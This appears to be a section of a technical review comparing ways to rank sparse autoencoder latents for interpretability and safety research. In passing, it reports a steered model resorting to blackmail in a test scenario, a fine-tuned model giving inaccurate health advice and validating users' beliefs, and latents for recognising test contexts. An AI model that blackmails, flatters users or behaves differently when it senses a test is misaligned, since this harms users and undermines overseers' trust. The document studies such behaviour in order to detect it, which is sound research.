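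The main weakness of contrast scores is that two sets of text usually differ in more than the property of interest. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) points out that a model's reasoning often contains cue words such as "wait", so a latent that only detects the cue can look like a reasoning latent. Kialy and colleagues use the same word in both sets, which is a good defence against this. A study of personas could similarly have different characters say the same sentences.

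### Information about a label

Mutual information measures how much a latent's firing reveals about which set a token came from. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, gives a formula for two equally likely sets in which the latent has densities $p_T$ and $p_C$:

$$I_i = H\!\left(\frac{p_T+p_C}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_T) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_C).$$

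This score treats firing and silence alike. A latent with densities of 3% and 1% scores about 0.004 bits, and so does one with densities of 97% and 99%. Scoring by the ratio of the densities would heavily favour the rare latent, because its densities differ by a factor of 3, while the other latent's differ by a factor of 1.02.

Morise used the sum of this quantity over all latents to design steering vectors. In an experiment with harmful and harmless answers, a version based on how quickly the sum changes under steering gave the safest answers to jailbreak prompts of the steering methods tested. A latent could rank highly without firing much more often in one set of answers than in the other. Six of the ten most influential latents responded to phrases used to manage the conversation, such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing", which don't directly concern safety.

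Ranking latents by their individual mutual information goes back at least to *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024), which studied whether a model answers from memory or from a document in its prompt. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* that, at one layer of Gemma 2 9B, this ranking placed latents with weak effects above the most useful one, and steering with some single latents worked better than steering with all the selected ones together. They suggest that a strong latent activates others, which then correlate with the behaviour but contribute little to it.

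Their remedy is to steer each candidate separately, record which other latents become more active, and keep those that become more active for many candidates. They measure how much a latent's activation rises, because a latent that already fires on nearly every example can't fire much more often.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) compared four selection scores. The table shows the success rate (%) of steering text to be more positive or negative (sentiment) and less toxic.

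| Score | Llama 2 7B, sentiment | Llama 2 7B, toxicity | Gemma 2 2B, sentiment | Gemma 2 2B, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.2 | 62.8 | 38.5 | 62.5 |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.7 | 80.8 | 46.9 | 73.8 |
| Difference in density | 47.4 | 73.1 | 47.6 | 72.9 |
| Both differences | 45.1 | 72.3 | 50.0 | 73.7 |
| Mutual information | 65.6 | 76.6 | 44.4 | 71.3 |

Mutual information did best in one column and worst in two, so there is no clear winner. Liu and colleagues also replaced the lower half of a top-100 list with latents drawn at random from ranks 50 to 150, and some of the resulting sets steered better than the original list.

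SAEs can split a feature into several latents, some of which get low scores, so selecting only the top-ranked latents may miss part of the feature. In one study, adding latents whose directions resemble those of the top-ranked ones improved the average success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and score, by up to 4.5 percentage points. Grouping similar directions could also help recover a persona signal that a frequency penalty had split into rarer latents.

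### Effects on the model's output

These scores measure association, which can be a poor guide to what the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual questions incorrectly. They ranked latents by how closely their directions matched a truth probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each latent. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings.

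They then removed latents and counted how many answers changed. Removing 23 latents that ranked highly on both lists changed 10.5% of answers on average, compared with 5.9% for 23 that ranked highly only on the probe's list and 1.0% for 23 random ones. The gap between shared and probe-only latents was smaller on held-out statements, where removing them changed 12.2% and 8.5% of answers, respectively.

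The direct way to get a causal score is to steer with each latent, and Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found a cheap way to do it. They list the 20 tokens that a latent's direction promotes most, activate the latent strongly on a neutral prompt, and find which listed token the model now considers most likely. If that token has rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and probability $p$, the output score is the rise in

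$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

caused by the intervention. This takes only one run of the model per latent. On a steering benchmark, keeping only latents with a score of at least 0.1 improved the result from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31.

But the output score could easily miss a persona, because it detects latents that immediately make particular words more likely. Latents in the middle layers mostly scored low. A latent for evaluation awareness in those layers might affect behaviour through many later computations without promoting any characteristic word.

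Ablation avoids this problem by setting a latent to zero and measuring the rise in the model's prediction loss. However, the latents it ranks highest can be artifacts of SAE training. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 of a random 50. Several latents together reconstruct the direction of greatest variation, and the unwanted parts of their own directions cancel out. Removing one latent makes it look important because the unwanted parts of the others no longer fully cancel.

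Delisle and Tan suggest excluding latents that align with $v_1$, the direction of greatest variation, from the ranking. For a latent with direction $d_i$, the alignment is $\cos^2(d_i, v_1)$. Excluding these latents made the top of the ranking reproducible without retraining. This method targets a known source of error more precisely than a frequency cutoff does, but it would also remove any useful signal lying along $v_1$.

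### Attribution and signals present in every prompt

Ablating every latent separately is too expensive for an SAE with two million of them. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore approximate the effect with gradients. If $a_t$ is the activation at prompt token $t$, $\bar a$ is a baseline average over many prompts, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss on a given completion, the attribution of latent $i$ is

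$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big).$$

They generate a good and a bad completion from the same prompt and subtract one attribution from the other. The prompt's activations are the same in both cases, so only the gradients differ:

$$\delta_{i,t} - \delta'_{i,t} = -\big((g_t - g'_t)\cdot d_i\big)\,\big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big).$$

A latent that is equally active before both completions can therefore score highly if it makes the bad one more likely, even though the difference between its activations is zero. This helps find an objective or persona that is present in every conversation but only sometimes leads to bad behaviour. As with mean-centring, though, the baseline has to come from suitable text, because an average over chats would cancel a signal that has the same strength in every chat.

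Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested the method on a model they had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of completions. The top 100 latents by attribution included more that could steer models towards or away from misalignment than the top 100 by difference in activation. The same latent, associated with provocative language, ranked first in this experiment and in another on unwanted validation of users' beliefs. The gradient is only an approximation, and it works poorly when a latent's effect changes sharply with its strength.

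### When selection and suppression disagree

A latent can look specific to the target text even though its direction matters more for other text. Seo and Kim (2026) studied this in *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, using a model that generates text by repeatedly filling in masked tokens. They scored each latent by its average squared activation on text about cyberattacks minus the same average on general text. They then trained the model to shrink its activations along the directions of the 64 highest-scoring latents at each of three layers.

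They give a simple example of how this can go wrong. Suppose a latent has direction $u$, and the activation is $a\,u$ on the text to forget and $-b\,u$ on the text to retain, with $b$ larger than $a$. The latent can't take negative values, so it fires only on the text to forget, and its selection score is $a^2$. But suppression acts on the whole axis, where the difference in squared length is $a^2 - b^2$. This is negative, so the intervention affects the text to retain more than the text to forget.

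Measurements on real text showed the same mismatch at two of three stages of generation. The two columns use different scales, so only their signs are comparable.

| Stage | Selection score, forget minus retain | Squared length along the directions, forget minus retain |
|---|---|---|
| Early | +457 | −905 |
| Middle | +364 | −332 |
| Late | +342 | +946 |

This problem especially affects dense latents because most of them belong to antipodal pairs, so suppressing one latent's direction also suppresses its partner. Subtracting only the latent's own contribution, $f_i d_i$, leaves the partner's half of the axis intact.

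Suppression can also appear to work because it breaks the model. At a high strength, Seo and Kim's method cut accuracy on cybersecurity questions from 43.0% to 26.8%, while random SAE directions cut it to 30.2%. But when they asked the model to write out its answers, 91% of the responses were empty.

### Downstream connections

Another clue to a latent's effect is which later features it activates. In a note from May 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team ranked each feature's downstream connections by a score that is roughly

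$$w_{ij} = (e_j \cdot d_i)\,c_{ij},$$

where $d_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ writes, $e_j$ is the direction that a later feature $j$ reads, and $c_{ij}$ measures how much the two are active together.

Two features in one model both seemed to represent the colour green. When researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, inhibiting one feature changed the answer to red, but inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature connected mainly to features for hexadecimal colour codes, and inhibiting it did change the answer when they asked for the hex value of green. A causal score based on one question can therefore miss a feature that matters for another.

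The team then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar features and asked which one in each group would affect the output. They scored its rankings from 0, if the right feature came first, to 1, if it came last. Random guessing would average 0.5. When Opus saw only the text on which each feature fired most, it scored 0.457. Adding downstream features improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the tokens each feature promotes improved it to 0.355.

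This is a modest improvement on a small test, and the team presents the note as preliminary. An audit provides a more encouraging example. Of several features related to desperation, only one connected to features for acting on desperation rather than just discussing it. Steering with that feature made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario, but steering with the others did not. The method may help less with dense latents, since a latent that fires everywhere is active alongside every later feature, so $c_{ij}$ does little to pick out the important ones.

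### Treating dense latents as a subspace

The subspace spanned by the dense latents is more stable across training runs than the individual latents, so it may be better to test them together, as Sun and colleagues did in their retraining experiment. When they searched for position signals, they measured the residual stream along each latent's direction rather than the latent's activation, because a direction might carry information even when the latent is below its firing threshold.

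The same idea gives a quick check on a frequency cutoff. Let $m$ be the difference between the mean activations on the target and contrast sets, and let the columns of $Q$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the dense subspace. The share of the difference that lies in this subspace is

$$\frac{\|Q^\top m\|^2}{\|m\|^2}.$$

If the difference between the two sets pointed in a random direction, 20 dense directions in a 2,000-dimensional stream would hold about 1% of it. If the actual share is 40%, dropping the dense latents would discard much of what separates the sets. Activations tend to vary most along dense directions, so even an unrelated contrast, such as one between two topics, may have a share above 1%. Researchers should compare the two shares. A high share doesn't show what the signal means or whether the model uses it.

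### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers want to know which latents show that a model treats a conversation as a test, and whether those latents affect how often it refuses requests. They measure the density of five latents on three kinds of text, then suppress each latent during tests and record the change in the refusal rate.

| Latent | Web text | Ordinary chats | Tests | Change in refusals |
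|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma detector | 5% | 4% | 4% | 0 points |
| Position tracker | 45% | 45% | 45% | 5 points |
| Assistant identity | 0.3% | 90% | 90% | 15 points |
| Test context | 0.1% | 3% | 85% | 6 points |
| Chemistry topic | 0.5% | 0.6% | 14% | 1 point |

The next table shows which latents pass three kinds of filter: a 2% frequency cutoff on each of two corpora, a minimum density difference of 10 points for each of two contrasts, and a minimum change in refusals of 3 points.

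| Latent | Cutoff, web text | Cutoff, chats | Tests against chats | Chats against web text | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma detector | drops | drops | drops | drops | drops |
| Position tracker | drops | drops | drops | drops | keeps |
| Assistant identity | keeps | drops | drops | keeps | keeps |
| Test context | keeps | drops | keeps | drops | keeps |
| Chemistry topic | keeps | keeps | keeps | drops | drops |

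The cutoff on chats leaves only the chemistry latent. Researchers who apply this cutoff before comparing tests with chats would conclude that chemistry is the best sign of a test, when the tests merely contain more chemistry questions. Without the cutoff, the test-context latent ranks first, with 0.59 bits of mutual information compared with 0.06 for chemistry.

The cutoff on web text does much better because both safety-relevant latents are rare there. Comparing tests with chats misses the Assistant latent because it is equally common in both, but comparing chats with web text finds it. The position tracker passes the causal test spuriously, because suppressing it garbles some answers and the grader counts those as refusals. Tiwari and colleagues guarded against this by checking that the model still gave a valid "True" or "False" after each intervention.

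### A proposed procedure

The evidence suggests the following order of work. It is a proposal, and nobody has tested the whole sequence on a safety problem.

1. State the question, including the behaviour that the signal should affect. "Find latents for test awareness that change refusals" is specific enough to test, whereas "find interesting latents" is not.
2. Choose a contrast set in which the signal is absent or different, and match it to the target set in topic, format and length. For a signal that may be present in every chat, include text outside the chat format or activations from another version of the model.
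3. Report each latent's density on at least two corpora, such as web text and the conversations under study. A large gap between them is itself a reason to look more closely.
4. Rank all latents before filtering any. Use differences in both density and mean activation, count decreases as well as increases, and group latents with similar directions. Then test the highest-ranked ones causally, with random latents as controls and a check that the output still makes sense.
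5. If a display or an intervention needs a cutoff, apply it at this point and keep a list of what it dropped. The list should include each latent's densities, its contrast score and any antipodal partner.
6. Rerun the analysis with the cutoff lifted. If the conclusions change, report both versions and examine the latents responsible.

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) followed a similar order when studying refusal in *Look Before You Steer*. They ranked latents by a contrast between harmful prompts and neutral text, kept the top 300, and then discarded those that barely changed the model's output.

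The procedure can rank only signals that have latents. If the decoder bias has absorbed a signal, researchers need to compare the raw activations. They can add the slow latents of a persistent SAE to the ranking in the same way as ordinary latents.

### Labour, compute and false positives

Reading the list of dropped latents takes the most labour, but the list's length is limited because densities add up to the average number of latents active per token. With an average of 64 active per token, at most 3,200 latents can have a density above 2%, and at most 640 can have one above 10%, however large the dictionary is. Far fewer latents are nearly always on. At the typical share Zhang and Wang found, a dictionary of 131,072 latents would have about 26 to 52 of them. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each could examine 50 in about a day.

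Contrast scores take little compute because one run over each dataset scores every latent. Attribution also takes fairly little, since one backward pass per completion covers the whole dictionary. Steering takes much more. Khan and colleagues tried eight strengths on 100 prompts, which comes to 80,000 completions for 100 latents. They found that latents with close neighbours in the dictionary tended to need less steering, which could help researchers choose a starting strength, but the correlation was about −0.55 at its strongest and often much weaker.

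Lifting the cutoff will also produce more false positives. A test with a false positive rate of one in a thousand would flag about 131 of 131,072 latents by chance. Persistent latents make this worse because the tokens of a conversation aren't independent. Suppose a latent is active throughout a random half of conversations and inactive in the rest. With 20 conversations in each set, the difference in density would have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points by chance alone. Treating 200 tokens from each conversation as independent would put that standard deviation at about 1 point, so an ordinary chance difference would look highly significant. Researchers can avoid this by shuffling the labels of whole conversations rather than single tokens, and by confirming the highest-ranked latents on new conversations.
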